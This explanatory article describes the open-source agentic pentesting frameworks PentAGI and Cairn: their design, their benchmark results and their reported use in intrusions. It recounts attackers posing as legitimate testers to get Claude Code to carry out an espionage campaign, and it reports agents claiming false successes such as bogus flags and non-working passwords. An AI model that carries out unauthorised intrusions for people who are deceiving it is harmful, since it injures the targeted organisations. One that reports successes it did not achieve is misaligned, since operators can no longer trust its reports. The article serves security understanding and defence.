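# PentAGI and Cairn in real intrusions since August 2026

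## Penetration testing and the AI agents that automate it

PentAGI and Cairn are open-source programs that let AI models carry out penetration tests with little human direction. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Anyone can download the programs, including people without authorisation to test anything. Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant have named both among the tools they have seen in real intrusions since late August 2026.

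### What separates a test from a crime

Penetration testers use much the same techniques as criminals, but they reach an agreement with the system's owner before the first attack. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, managers approve the test and set its goals, and nobody touches the target. The written plan lists the systems the testers may attack and those they must leave alone, such as a payroll database too important to risk. If another company hosts part of the network, it usually has to consent in writing as well. The plan also records the internet addresses the testers will use, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack. Afterwards, the owner receives a report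 that describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and explains how to fix them.

The law depends on the same permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access", as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* gives some room to people who look for flaws without a contract, directing prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access an offence, and TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records a parliamentary debate in February 2026 on whether researchers need a statutory defence. Because these rules concern what a person does and with whose consent, having a copy of PentAGI or Cairn does not show whether its owner is a tester or a threat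 actor, the security industry's term for a person or group that attacks systems without authorisation.

### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under fifteen goals. A simpler sequence is enough to follow most cases.

An attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out which machines an organisation has on the internet and what software they run. The attacker then looks for a weakness, such as a known flaw in an outdated program, a careless setting or a reused password. Automated scanners can compare software versions with public lists of flaws, but they raise many false alarms, and the only way to find out whether a flaw is real is to try to exploit it.

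If the attempt works, the attacker has initial access, often with only the limited rights of an ordinary user or a single program. Many attackers then install a way to return. On a web server this is commonly a webshell, a small program that lets them control the server remotely. Privilege escalation means gaining further rights, ideally those of an administrator. Lateral movement means using the first machine, and any passwords found on it, to reach other machines that are not visible from outside the network. The last stage in an espionage case is usually exfiltration, which means copying data out of the network.

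The stages seldom happen in order, because each new machine or password gives the attacker more to explore and sends the work back to discovery. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad search across many possible entrances, followed by a deep push along the promising ones, with constant decisions about when to give up on a path. An intrusion begins only at initial access. Scanning a thousand organisations without getting into any of them is hostile activity, but not an intrusion. The distinction matters a good deal with software that can scan all night.

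### From a language model to an agent

A language model by itself only produces text, so it can describe how to attack a server but cannot connect to one. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, a program executes it, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), a study of agents on a practice network, describes a typical arrangement. The model plans, an executor runs the proposed command and returns the output and any error message, and a validator compares the result with the goal to decide whether the agent should continue, retry or stop. A memory stores the history.

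Suppose the goal is to break into a practice web server. The model requests a list of the services on it, and the executor runs a scanner and returns the list. One entry is an outdated program, so the model requests a check for a flaw known to affect that version. The check fails, and the error message goes back to the model, which corrects its request or tries another way in. Unlike the steps in an ordinary attack script, these were not written in advance.

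An agentic pentesting framework is software that gives such agents what they need for a whole penetration test. Google also uses the term "agentic offensive framework". The framework provides tools such as scanners, a web browser and programs that exploit known flaws. Human testers have long worked from virtual machines, which are simulated computers inside a real one. Frameworks commonly give their agents a similar isolated environment to run the tools in, so that a badly chosen command damages a disposable machine instead of the operator's own.

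Memory is a harder problem because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and a long test produces far more. As they work, simple agents add notes to the model's instructions (the "scratchpad" that *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) describes), while larger frameworks store findings in a database outside the model. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs and attributed 18% of the failures to agents losing information they had found earlier, such as a password they later needed.

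Many frameworks also divide the work. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li et al., 2026) found the same basic roles in most designs: a planner that breaks the goal into tasks, an executor that operates the tools, and a summariser that shortens long outputs so the model can handle them. PentAGI, which *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) uses as a realistic example of current systems, has agents that hand work to one another in this way. Some frameworks also have a web control panel where the operator sets tasks and watches their progress.

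An agent's framework contributes less to its skill than the framework's complexity suggests. Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source frameworks on a common set of web-hacking challenges and compared them with two general-purpose coding agents that had only short instructions. The coding agents scored 72 and 69, above most of the specialised frameworks. Deng and colleagues tested five systems on a similar set of challenges. The systems completed between 27% and 39% of the challenges with the model GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with the newer GPT-5, so the better model raised every score and narrowed the gap between designs.

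Models have improved since those tests. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite trials in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help, though on a small and weakly defended network. An operator who connects an existing framework to a newer model can therefore expect better results without changing the framework's code. The framework mostly adds convenience and persistence, which are useful to an attacker with many targets and little patience.

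### Attackers and borrowed tools

Attackers were using testers' software long before any of it contained a language model. Metasploit is an open-source collection of exploits, programs that each take advantage of a particular flaw. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that testers use to control machines they have already broken into. Both have turned up in criminal and espionage cases for many years. They save attackers from writing their own tools, and because legitimate testers use them too, finding one on a network does not identify who put it there.

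T Y and Nath (2026) note in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* that Metasploit and similar programs automated individual tasks, but a human analyst still decided what to do next. When the software also makes those decisions, one operator can pursue more targets at once, the pace no longer depends on how fast a person reads the output, and the operator may need less skill.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that an agent that adapts at each step may take a different route into each network. Older automated attacks, such as computer worms, follow the same steps on every machine, so a single patch or detection rule can stop all of them. Any estimate of how far adaptation defeats existing defences is still partly a forecast, since agents also rely on well-known scanners and flaws, which defenders already know how to look for.

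Attackers had begun to use agentic testing tools before PentAGI or Cairn drew attention. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that a threat actor with suspected links to China had used two such tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google wrote that the model was now "an active participant in the offensive chain" instead of a passive adviser. The activity it described included reconnaissance and checking weaknesses, but no confirmed intrusion.

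### The campaign of September 2025

The best-documented precedent is the operation described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built their own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

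Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its likely intelligence value. In one sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic based this estimate on the volume and rhythm of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, too fast for a person to make by hand.

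It measures effort, however, and the people still made most of the important decisions. They chose the targets and the data to take, and they approved the move from reconnaissance to attack and the use of stolen passwords on further machines. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. A model that receives only its instructions and the output of its tools can do little to check this claim, because the authorisation that makes a test lawful exists outside the conversation.

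The attackers wrote little new malware and relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools. Their own development work went into connecting those tools to the model and keeping track of progress. An agentic pentesting framework supplies that connecting layer ready-made, so a group repeating the operation in 2026 could download much of what these attackers had to build.

### How outsiders learn what attackers use

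Evidence about attacks with these frameworks comes mainly from investigations at victims, attackers' own servers and internet scans, each useful for answering a different question.

An incident-response team examines logs, files and the machines that the attacker entered inside the victim's network. It is the best source for establishing that an intrusion took place and what harm it did, but it is weaker on the attacker's methods. The framework and the model usually run on computers that the attacker controls, so the victim sees only the traffic and commands that arrive from them. A scan leaves much the same trace whether a person or a model started it. An unusually fast pace may point to an agent, but ordinary scripts are also fast. Security firms also protect their clients' identities and often merge several sources into one account. Google's report of May 2026 drew on Mandiant's investigations,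 activity involving its Gemini models and separate research, and Google did not say which of these revealed the use of Hexstrike and Strix.

Attackers sometimes leave their own servers open, with a control panel that has no password or a folder that anyone can read. Such a server may hold the operator's instructions, the list of targets and the agent's notes on every step, which makes it the best evidence of which framework the attacker used and how much a person intervened.

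But the agent wrote many of those notes, and agents sometimes report successes that never happened. Anthropic found that Claude had claimed to have passwords that did not work and had presented public information as a major discovery. In tests by Peng and colleagues, 8 of the 13 frameworks reported at least one false "flag", the secret text that proves a practice challenge has been solved, and switching to stronger models did not fix the problem. An entry that marks a target as compromised is therefore only a lead until stolen files, server logs or the victim confirm it. Evidence from open servers also over-represents careless operators.

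Scanning services contact addresses across the internet and record what answers, so researchers can estimate how widely a framework is installed by searching those records for its control panel. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), published in November by Cisco's threat research group Talos, reports more than 700 PentAGI installations reachable from the internet. Some may belong to attackers, and others to professional testers, students or people who tried the program once and forgot to switch it off. The scan also misses installations hidden behind a firewall, as a careful attacker's would be, so the number used maliciously could be lower or higher than the count.

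## PentAGI's release in 2025 and how it works

PentAGI, whose installations Talos counted, comes from VXControl, a software developer that publishes its work on the code-hosting site GitHub. The name is short for "Penetration testing Artificial General Intelligence", although the program contains no AI model of its own. It connects other developers' models to penetration testing tools.

### VXControl and the first release

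Little is public about the people behind VXControl. A licence notice names a company, VXControl LLC-FZ, as the distributor of official releases, and the copyright line credits only a "PentAGI Development Team". The developer previously made defensive software. VXControl's *SOLDR* describes an endpoint detection and response system, which watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack and reacts to them. Ecosyste.ms' *System of Orchestration, Lifecycle control, Detection and Response*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, dates the SOLDR repository to November 2022 and its last change to December 2023. SOLDR attracted few followers. PentAGI shares some of its design, including a web control panel and several monitoring programs.

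VXControl created the PentAGI repository on 6 January 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. On the project's main page, *PentAGI*, VXControl describes the intended users as "information security professionals, researchers, and enthusiasts". The code carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the program for any purpose, without VXControl's approval, as long as they keep the copyright notice. Only VXControl's optional cloud services, such as its threat intelligence, require a key and acceptance of terms.

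On 23 March 2025 PentAGI had 105 stars on GitHub, which work roughly like bookmarks, and 19 forks, which are copies that other people can change and run independently. On 25 March 2026 VXControl's GitHub profile showed 13,544 stars and 1,688 forks for the project. *PentAGI Review* (Niels, 2026), a company blog post from that month, dates the surge to early 2026 and describes both excitement and scepticism about the promise of a full test without human intervention. The growth continued after version 2.1.0 came out on 29 May, and DEV.co's *pentagi* lists 18,500 stars and 2,500 forks in July.

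Four Signals' *[GitHub Trending] vxcontrol/pentagi* (2026) shows the project on GitHub's trending list on 12 September, seven weeks before Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) named it among the tools used in real intrusions. However, stars measure attention. Many people star programs they never install, and an attacker has no reason to star one.

### The licence audit

VXControl withdrew the source code sometime before early April 2026. Another GitHub user's copy of the project page, d3vn0mi's *PentAGI*, contains the notice VXControl posted at the time. In it, VXControl announced an audit of the code for conflicts with "copyleft" licences and promised to restore access within a week. The notice is undated, and it is unclear whether the audit took longer than planned.

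Most of PentAGI was under the MIT licence, but it included a software kit for connecting to VXControl's cloud services, which the company had put under AGPL-3.0. This is a copyleft licence, which lets people reuse code only if they release their own version under the same terms. VXControl had exempted its own official version, but anyone who published a fork had to remove the kit, release their whole application as open source or buy a commercial licence. By 8 April 2026 the code was public again, and VXControl's repository list showed the kit under the MIT licence too.

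While the source code was offline during the audit, people who had already downloaded it kept their copies, and the project page still offered a ready-made installer. The audit was unrelated to misuse, but this suggests limits to what withdrawing the code can achieve.

### How PentAGI divides the work

PentAGI organises its work in four levels: flows, tasks, subtasks and actions. A flow is the whole job, such as testing one server. Each flow contains tasks, each task contains subtasks, and each subtask goes to one type of agent. Actions are the single steps within a subtask, such as running a command or searching the web. Splitting the job this way means an agent needs only the information relevant to its current step, and a failed step need not end the whole test. Cairn has a different design, but its nearest equivalent to a flow is a project.

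An orchestrator agent receives the goal and coordinates three specialists. The researcher gathers information about the target and looks up known weaknesses, the developer plans the attack, and the executor runs the commands. They seldom work in a fixed order, since a failed command may require more research or a new plan.

VXControl's settings list 13 types of agent, including a "searcher", a "coder", an "installer" and a "pentester". An "adviser" can suggest another approach, and a "reflector" steps in when a model repeatedly fails to produce a usable tool request. An operator can assign a different model to each type, for example a cheap one for searching and a stronger one for planning.

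PentAGI saves every command and its output in a database, along with whether the action succeeded. It stores the agents' observations and conclusions as separate entries. An investigator who obtained the database could compare an agent's conclusions with the tools' output. This would help catch false reports of success, although a tool's output can also mislead.

### Containers and tools

The agents run their tools in Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs and separate it from the rest of the computer. PentAGI chooses a container to suit the task. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* reports that the default for security work is Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for penetration testers.

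The Kali container comes with more than 20 established security tools. For example, nmap finds machines on a network and the services they offer, Metasploit provides a collection of exploits, and sqlmap tests whether a website lets outsiders send instructions to its database. The agents can also use a web browser and several search engines, including one for exploits, to look up flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

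VXControl describes the containers as "complete isolation", but the program that manages them normally runs with full administrator rights on the host. For serious use, the project recommends moving the containers to a second server, so that untrusted code does not run beside the control panel and the database. Both arrangements protect only the operator, because the target receives the same traffic whether or not the tool runs in a container.

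### Memory

PentAGI has three kinds of memory. Working memory contains the current goal and the state of the task, episodic memory records past actions and their results, and long-term memory keeps findings and successful methods for later jobs.

PentAGI's long-term memory uses a vector store. A separate model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. An agent facing an unfamiliar login page can then retrieve notes about comparable pages even if those notes use different words. In principle, this makes the program more useful the longer someone runs it, but VXControl has not published measurements of how much old notes improve new tests.

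Operators can add a knowledge graph, a database that records connections such as which program a server runs, which flaws that program has, and which tools can exploit them. Help Net Security notes that the graph is off by default and needs an OpenAI account to extract the connections, even if the agents use another company's models.

When an agent's conversation grows too long for the model, PentAGI replaces older parts with summaries and, by default, keeps up to about 50 kilobytes of the most recent section. This is one way to address the loss of earlier findings that Deng and colleagues described. A summary can also omit details, but the original output stays in the database, where an agent can search for it.

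### Commercial and local models

PentAGI works with more than ten model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon Bedrock, DeepSeek and the makers of the Qwen and Kimi models. It can also use a model that runs on the operator's own hardware. According to VXControl's guide, one such model, Qwen3.5-27B, can run at least 12 flows at once on four high-end graphics cards. Organisations need a local model if they test networks with no internet connection or cannot send details of their weaknesses to another company.

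Smaller models get stuck more easily, so VXControl offers two kinds of supervision for them, both off by default. In one, a planning agent writes three to seven steps before a specialist starts work. In the other, an adviser reviews progress when an agent has made the same kind of request five times, or ten requests in all. In VXControl's own tests with Qwen3.5-27B, using both doubled the quality of the results but required two to three times as much time and text.

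### One authorised test, step by step

Suppose a university hires a tester to check a laboratory server before students start using it, and agrees to the test in writing. The tester enters the server's address and the goal in PentAGI's control panel and chooses a model. PentAGI opens a flow, and the orchestrator searches long-term memory for similar jobs. It then sets up three tasks: finding out what the server runs, testing the likely weaknesses and writing a report.

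The first subtask goes to the researcher. A scan from inside the container shows a file-sharing service and a web application. The researcher looks up both versions and finds that the web application is outdated and has a published flaw that may expose its database. It saves this result and returns it to the orchestrator.

The orchestrator passes the finding to the developer, which searches the stored notes for suitable techniques and draws up a plan to confirm that the flaw is present and then read one harmless record as proof. The executor retrieves guidance on the right tool and carries out each step of the plan as a separate action. The first attempt fails because the server rejects the format of the request. The executor reports the failure, the orchestrator requests a revised plan from the developer, and the second attempt returns the record.

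PentAGI then produces a report that describes the flaw and how to exploit it. The tester has watched the flow in the control panel and could have paused it at any point, but did not have to approve each step. The tester still has to check that the finding is real and explain to the university how to fix the flaw.

### Claims of autonomy and independent results

VXControl calls PentAGI "fully autonomous", which fairly describes the steps between the goal and the report. The operator still chooses the target, goal and model, and has to judge the results. Autonomy is also little evidence of skill, since a program can work for hours without help and find nothing.

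The most detailed independent test is *From Controlled to the Wild*, by researchers at the Portuguese security company Ethiack and the University of Notre Dame. They ran PentAGI 2.0.0, the testing framework Strix and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code against three deliberately vulnerable web applications, in which security experts had listed 108 flaws. The agents received only an address and an instruction to find and exploit everything they could, and each combination of agent and language model had three attempts at each target. The researchers checked a language model's judgement against 50 findings that people had already classified, then used it to compare the reported flaws with the experts' list.

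Claude Code did best overall and was the cheapest and fastest. PentAGI had the second-best combined score for finding real flaws and avoiding false alarms. It scored highest when more dangerous flaws earned more points, but it also raised the most false alarms, took longer and cost more.

All three programs ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which makes their differences easier to interpret. Excluding duplicates, about 70% of PentAGI's findings were real, compared with 81% for Claude Code and 95% for Strix. Strix had fewer false findings partly because it reported less, and PentAGI's share of the known flaws found was 17 percentage points higher than Strix's. The differences in accuracy and coverage between PentAGI and Claude Code were not statistically significant, although three attempts are too few to rule out a real gap.

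The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of program. Switching PentAGI from Claude Sonnet to GPT-5.4 raised the share of its findings that were real to about 82%, but it found fewer of the known flaws. With the open-weight models DeepSeek v3.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, the programs generally found even fewer. An operator who moves to a local model for privacy may get weaker results, though newer open models will have narrowed the gap since the test.

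When the researchers merged PentAGI's findings from three attempts with Claude Sonnet, false alarms accumulated faster than new discoveries, and the combined score fell below the average for a single attempt. In the same exercise, Strix nearly doubled the share of flaws it found and stayed comparatively precise.

The researchers caution against reading their results as a definitive ranking. They used the default settings, which leave PentAGI's optional supervision off, and gave every agent in a test the same model. PentAGI also wrote one long report where the other programs produced itemised lists, so the researchers had to use AI agents to convert it before scoring.

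The test is a weaker guide to PentAGI's usefulness to an attacker, because it measured how well the tool found flaws in practice applications, which had no security team watching and no wider network to move through. False alarms also matter less to an attacker, who can ignore nine reported flaws that fail if the tenth opens a way in, whereas a company that pays for a test has to investigate each one. The failed attempts still create traffic that a defender may notice, though. The results make it plausible that PentAGI could help someone gain initial access to a poorly maintained web server, but they provide almost no evidence about the later stages of an intrusion.

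### Safeguards against unauthorised use

VXControl's documentation describes no check that the operator has permission to test a target. The operator sets the scope of a test by typing it into the control panel. The optional planning agent prevents "scope creep" only in the sense that it keeps an agent on its current subtask, and it does not check who owns a server.

Most of the program's restrictions protect the operator's equipment and budget. By default, a main agent can make 100 tool requests and a supporting agent 20, so a model that gets stuck can't run indefinitely. The control panel requires a login and by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Talos could reach more than 700 installations from the internet, so their operators had presumably changed that setting, as would anyone who wanted to use PentAGI on a rented server.

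PentAGI could include a check that asks operators to prove they control a target, much as some online services ask a website's owner to place a particular file on the site. This might stop careless users and some inexperienced attackers, but it would be hard to enforce. The source code is public and the licence permits changes, so anyone with modest programming skills could remove the check and share the modified version.

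Commercial model providers are better placed to intervene, because they receive the agents' requests and can refuse them or close the account. Anthropic was able to detect the espionage campaign of September 2025 because it provided the model. If the agents use a local model, no provider sees their requests.

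## Cairn's release and how it works

Cairn appeared about fifteen months after PentAGI and has a much simpler design. PentAGI gives each agent a role, such as researcher or developer, while Cairn's agents are interchangeable. A shared record of everything they have found so far determines what they do next.

### The developer and the first release

Cairn's main GitHub page, oritera's *Cairn*, gives the developer's account name and links to an X profile and a Discord chat group, but includes no real name, employer or country. The licence notice tells companies to "contact me", which suggests one person, although the disclaimer mentions "developers and contributors". Cairn competed in a hacking contest in April 2026, and the organiser's archive, Tencent Cloud's *Tsec-Hackathon*, lists the team only as "Bytex".

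DEV.co's *Cairn*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, dates the repository to the same month. The code was online by 23 April, the date of Gen Agent Trust Hub's *cairn-ai-pentest* (2026), a security audit of an add-on for AI coding agents. The add-on's instructions told users to download Cairn, so someone had already begun building on the program.

Version 0.2.1 followed on 10 May, when AIPowerStacks, a directory of AI tools, listed 802 stars for the project. SourcePulse's *Cairn by oritera* shows 1,212 later that month, and DEV.co lists about 1,900 stars and 269 forks around the end of June. PentAGI had almost ten times as many stars in July. Despite its smaller following, Cairn is the framework attackers used in the intrusions described in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), a November report by Unit 42, the research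 group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

### A general search program

oritera calls Cairn a "general-purpose problem-solving engine" and presents penetration testing as the first field in which it has worked. A tester knows the target and can recognise success, but has to find the path between them. In Cairn, the starting point is the "origin" and the desired result is the "goal". Mathematical proofs have a similar structure, since a mathematician starts from known statements and can check whether the last line is the theorem, but does not know the steps in advance.

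The project page describes this as a search through a "state space", meaning all the situations that could arise. In a penetration test the space is practically endless, because each new password or service opens further options. The agents cannot try everything, so they must judge which directions are worth pursuing.

*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), an investigation by the security company NorForge, likewise describes Cairn as a general problem-solving program that people happen to use for penetration testing. However, all the results on the project page come from penetration testing. The claim that Cairn suits other fields is based on its structure, and the language models would have to supply most of the skill in those fields.

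Cairn is available under AGPL-3.0, the copyleft licence that VXControl once used for part of PentAGI. Its requirement to share source code also covers modified versions that other people use over a network. oritera sells a separate licence to companies that want to avoid this requirement. The AGPL does little to reveal misuse, because someone who modifies Cairn and keeps the result private does not have to publish anything.

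The project page also tells users to work only where they have explicit authorisation and says they are responsible for any harm. Like PentAGI's documentation, it does not describe any check that users have permission.

### Facts, intents and hints

Cairn uses a blackboard architecture, an AI design that researchers developed in the 1970s for speech recognition. The design resembles a group of experts who share a blackboard but never speak to one another. Each expert reads the board and adds a finding when they can, and others may build on it later. Cairn's agents, called workers, coordinate in the same way and exchange no direct messages.

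Tencent Cloud compares the method to an ant colony. An ant that finds food leaves a scent trail, and other ants follow it. Biologists call this stigmergy, which means coordination through traces left in a shared environment. The program's name fits the idea, since a cairn is a pile of stones that walkers build to mark a route.

Cairn's board contains three kinds of entry. A fact is a confirmed finding, such as "the server runs an outdated web application". An intent is a direction a worker has proposed but not yet explored, such as "find out whether the application has a known flaw". A hint is advice that a human operator can add at any time, and the workers see it when they next read the board.

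The facts and intents form a graph, a set of points joined by lines. An intent connects what the workers already know to something they want to find out, and exploring it produces a new fact. The control panel draws this graph as it grows from the origin towards the goal, so an operator can see which paths were productive.

### How a worker turns an intent into a fact

oritera describes the workers' method as an "OODA loop", a term from military strategy that stands for observe, orient, decide and act. A worker reads the whole graph, judges how far the project has come, chooses what to explore next and explores it. The result goes on the board as a new fact, and the loop starts again.

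Cairn divides the loop into separate tasks. A project begins with a "bootstrap" task, in which a worker tries to solve the whole problem directly. This may be enough for an easy project. If not, the attempt still produces a first finding for other workers to use.

The next step is a "reason" task, in which a worker reads the graph and decides whether the project has reached its goal. If it hasn't, the worker can propose one or more new intents or leave the board unchanged. In an "explore" task, a worker carries out one intent and reports one fact. This may take many commands, but the other workers see only the fact, which keeps the board much shorter than a full transcript.

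Two programs manage this process. The server stores the board and keeps it consistent, while the dispatcher reads the board, assigns tasks and starts the workers. The workers return their results in a fixed format, and the dispatcher enters them on the board so that the workers don't write on it themselves.

In *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, slabb (2026) ran a harmless trial of Cairn with a dummy worker in place of a real AI agent. The log shows that the dispatcher gave the worker a bootstrap task under the first intent, i001. The worker finished three seconds later, and the log links i001 to a fact, f001. These links let a reader trace a result back through the steps that led to it.

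### Three cycles in a four-room maze

Suppose an operator uses Cairn to find a way through a simulated maze. The origin is "you are in room A", and the goal is "find a route to the exit". The maze has four rooms, but the workers do not know this. To keep the example short, assume a worker can try only one door in each explore task.

The bootstrap worker looks for the exit, fails to find it and reports that room A has two doors. The board then develops like this:

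| Stage | Intents | Facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Try to find the exit directly | Room A has doors to rooms B and C |
| Cycle 1 | Enter room B; enter room C | Room B is a dead end with the number 472 on the wall; room C has a second door with a three-digit lock |
| Cycle 2 | Try 472 on the lock in room C | The number opens the lock, and the door leads to room D |
| Cycle 3 | Enter room D and look around | Room D contains the exit |

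In the first cycle, a worker reads the board, sees that the route is still unknown and proposes an intent for each door. Two workers then explore rooms B and C at the same time. The one in room B finds a number with no obvious use, and the one in room C finds a lock without a code.

In the second cycle, a worker on a reason task reads both facts on the shared board and proposes trying the number on the lock. This worker need not have explored either room, because the board holds everything relevant. Another worker tries the number, and the door opens.

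In the third cycle, a worker enters room D and finds the exit. A final reason task determines that the board contains a complete route from A through C to D, and the project ends.

An operator watching the maze could have helped or hindered the workers with hints. After the first cycle, the hint "numbers on walls may be codes" might have led a weaker model to the answer. A hint at the start to ignore the dead end in room B would have saved one task, but the workers would then have had to guess the code.

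### When a project is complete

A Cairn project can end after the bootstrap task or any later reason task, as soon as a worker concludes that the facts satisfy the goal. This works best if the operator has described success precisely, as in "Find the secret text on this practice server." With a goal like "test this server thoroughly", the worker has to decide how much testing is enough.

A language model makes this decision, which is the weak point. oritera defines a fact as "confirmed" and "objective", but the project page describes no independent check before the dispatcher records one. Agents sometimes report successes that never happened. If a worker does this, the false fact can mislead every worker that reads it, and may even lead one to end the project.

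In the maze, for instance, a worker might misread the number as 427. The next worker would find that 427 didn't open the lock and perhaps send someone back to room B. A false report that room D contains the exit would be harder to catch, because the project would end before anyone tried to leave.

### Parallel workers and separate projects

Each project normally has its own Docker container, in which several workers can follow different intents at once, as in the first cycle of the maze. The dispatcher can also run many projects at the same time. Extra workers are of little use when there is only one promising direction to explore.

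Each project has its own board, so workers in one project do not automatically see what workers in another have found, even when both have the same target. Unlike PentAGI, Cairn has no documented memory that carries lessons from one project to the next.

Between June and August 2026, oritera added a "local mode" that runs Cairn without containers. According to the August version of the project page, *Cairn*, the workers run directly on the operator's computer and use coding agents that are already logged in. The setup is simpler, but according to a warning on the page, the agents have the operator's own permissions and no sandbox. A badly chosen command could therefore damage the operator's files.

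Cairn's control panel, unlike PentAGI's, has no login, according to slabb, who read the source code and ran the program. Anyone who can reach the panel can read the whole board, including the goal, the operator's hints and the workers' findings.

### Coding agents as workers

Cairn supports three back ends, the programs that choose and run its workers' commands. They are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi, all coding agents that programmers use to write and test software. Each can already run commands, read error messages and try again, so Cairn mainly has to coordinate them.

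This may be a good division of labour, since general-purpose coding agents did well in the tests by Peng and colleagues. Cairn can also benefit when these agents improve, without any change to its own code. But a test with Cairn may succeed more because of the coding agent and its model than because of the blackboard.

For workers in containers, the operator enters the address and access key of a model service, which could let the coding agent use models other than its usual ones. As with PentAGI, the choice of model affects who can detect misuse.

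### Shared board or fixed roles

According to a summary in Tencent Cloud's archive, the team argues that fixed roles are a projection of human limits. People specialise because nobody has time to master every field, but a language model is trained on text about networks, databases and web applications, so making one agent a researcher and another a developer seems unnecessary.

Roles can help keep a task within the amount of text a model can handle at once, though. A specialist in VXControl's design receives only a small part of the job, whereas Cairn's workers read the full graph. Reading the full graph works well in a four-room maze but could strain that limit in a project with hundreds of facts.

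Cairn keeps some division of labour. Its reason tasks resemble planning and its explore tasks resemble execution, the basic split that Peng and colleagues found in most frameworks. But any worker can do either task, and the state of the board determines which comes next.

The shared board makes it easier to pass on findings and recover from crashes. PentAGI's researcher has to pass its findings to the developer through the orchestrator, and details that an agent later needs may be lost along the way, a problem that Deng and colleagues observed in failed runs. A Cairn worker can read a password that another worker found hours earlier, if that worker included it in its fact. If a worker crashes, its replacement can start from the board and loses only the unfinished exploration.

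A graph can also make an agent's work easier to review. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, another system in which agents coordinate only through a shared graph. It keeps a permanent log of every event, so a user can replay a run, branch off from an earlier point without repeating the work before it, and trace a result back to the model request that produced it. Nakajima contrasts this with memory based on searches and summaries, the approach PentAGI takes. Users can trace results in a similar way through Cairn's links between facts and intents, but its developers do not promise exact replay on the project page.

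The design also lets an operator supply just a target and a goal. Workers propose new intents from whatever the board contains, so nobody has to list the steps or assign them to specialists. The goal can be anything the operator can put into words, and the program needs no special role for it.

A PentAGI operator can also type in a target and a goal and leave the rest to the agents, so this is less of an advantage for Cairn than it may appear. Cairn mostly simplifies the software. VXControl had to define 13 types of agent for PentAGI, while oritera needed one kind of worker and three kinds of task for Cairn, none of them specific to hacking.

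### The Tencent contest

The only results on Cairn's project page come from the second Tencent Cloud Hackathon, a contest for AI agents that carry out penetration tests. The first edition, in November 2025, had 238 teams. Xi'Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025) explains that entrants had to build agents that could operate fully automatically, unlike players in an ordinary capture-the-flag contest. The second edition, in April 2026, had 610 teams with 1,345 participants.

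Only Cairn solved all 54 problems. Tencent Cloud puts the cost at 7,692 yuan (about 1,100 US dollars), or roughly 20 dollars per problem. It does not break the figure down, but model fees probably made up most of it. The organisers strictly limited manual hacking, so operators presumably had little chance to steer the workers with hints.

oritera adds that the complete system ran for the first time at four in the morning on the day of the contest. By this account, it had no training or tuning for the event, no specialised hacking tools, no searchable library of notes and no predefined roles. If so, the score shows how much a simple framework could get out of the models available in April 2026.

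Cairn finished third despite its perfect score, so the ranking must have depended on more than the number of problems solved. The winner, BreachWeave, divided the work between fixed roles (a manager, a solver and an observer) and had seven models compete in parallel. The program in seventh place, like Cairn, let its agents organise themselves. The teams also differed in their models, budgets and instructions, so the results can't show whether a shared board is better than fixed roles. A fairer test would run both designs with the same model and budget, but Cairn's project page reports no such comparison.

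The contest is stronger evidence that Cairn could find and exploit flaws in systems built for practice. Each problem had a solution and a clear sign of success, which suits a program that searches for a path to a defined goal, but a real organisation may have no flaw that the program can exploit.

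## The first reports of Cairn in attacks, August and September 2026

The intrusions that Google later linked to PentAGI and Cairn began in late August 2026. Both programs were easy to download by then, but apparently nobody had publicly reported an attack with either. Public reports of AI agents in attacks had covered other tools, such as the framework built around Claude Code in 2025 and Hexstrike and Strix, whose use Google described in May. On 8 September, Google described a thief who had worked very quickly with self-built agents. Two weeks later, the security company Gambit reported that a criminal was using Cairn to break into online retailers.

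### A credential theft in under six hours

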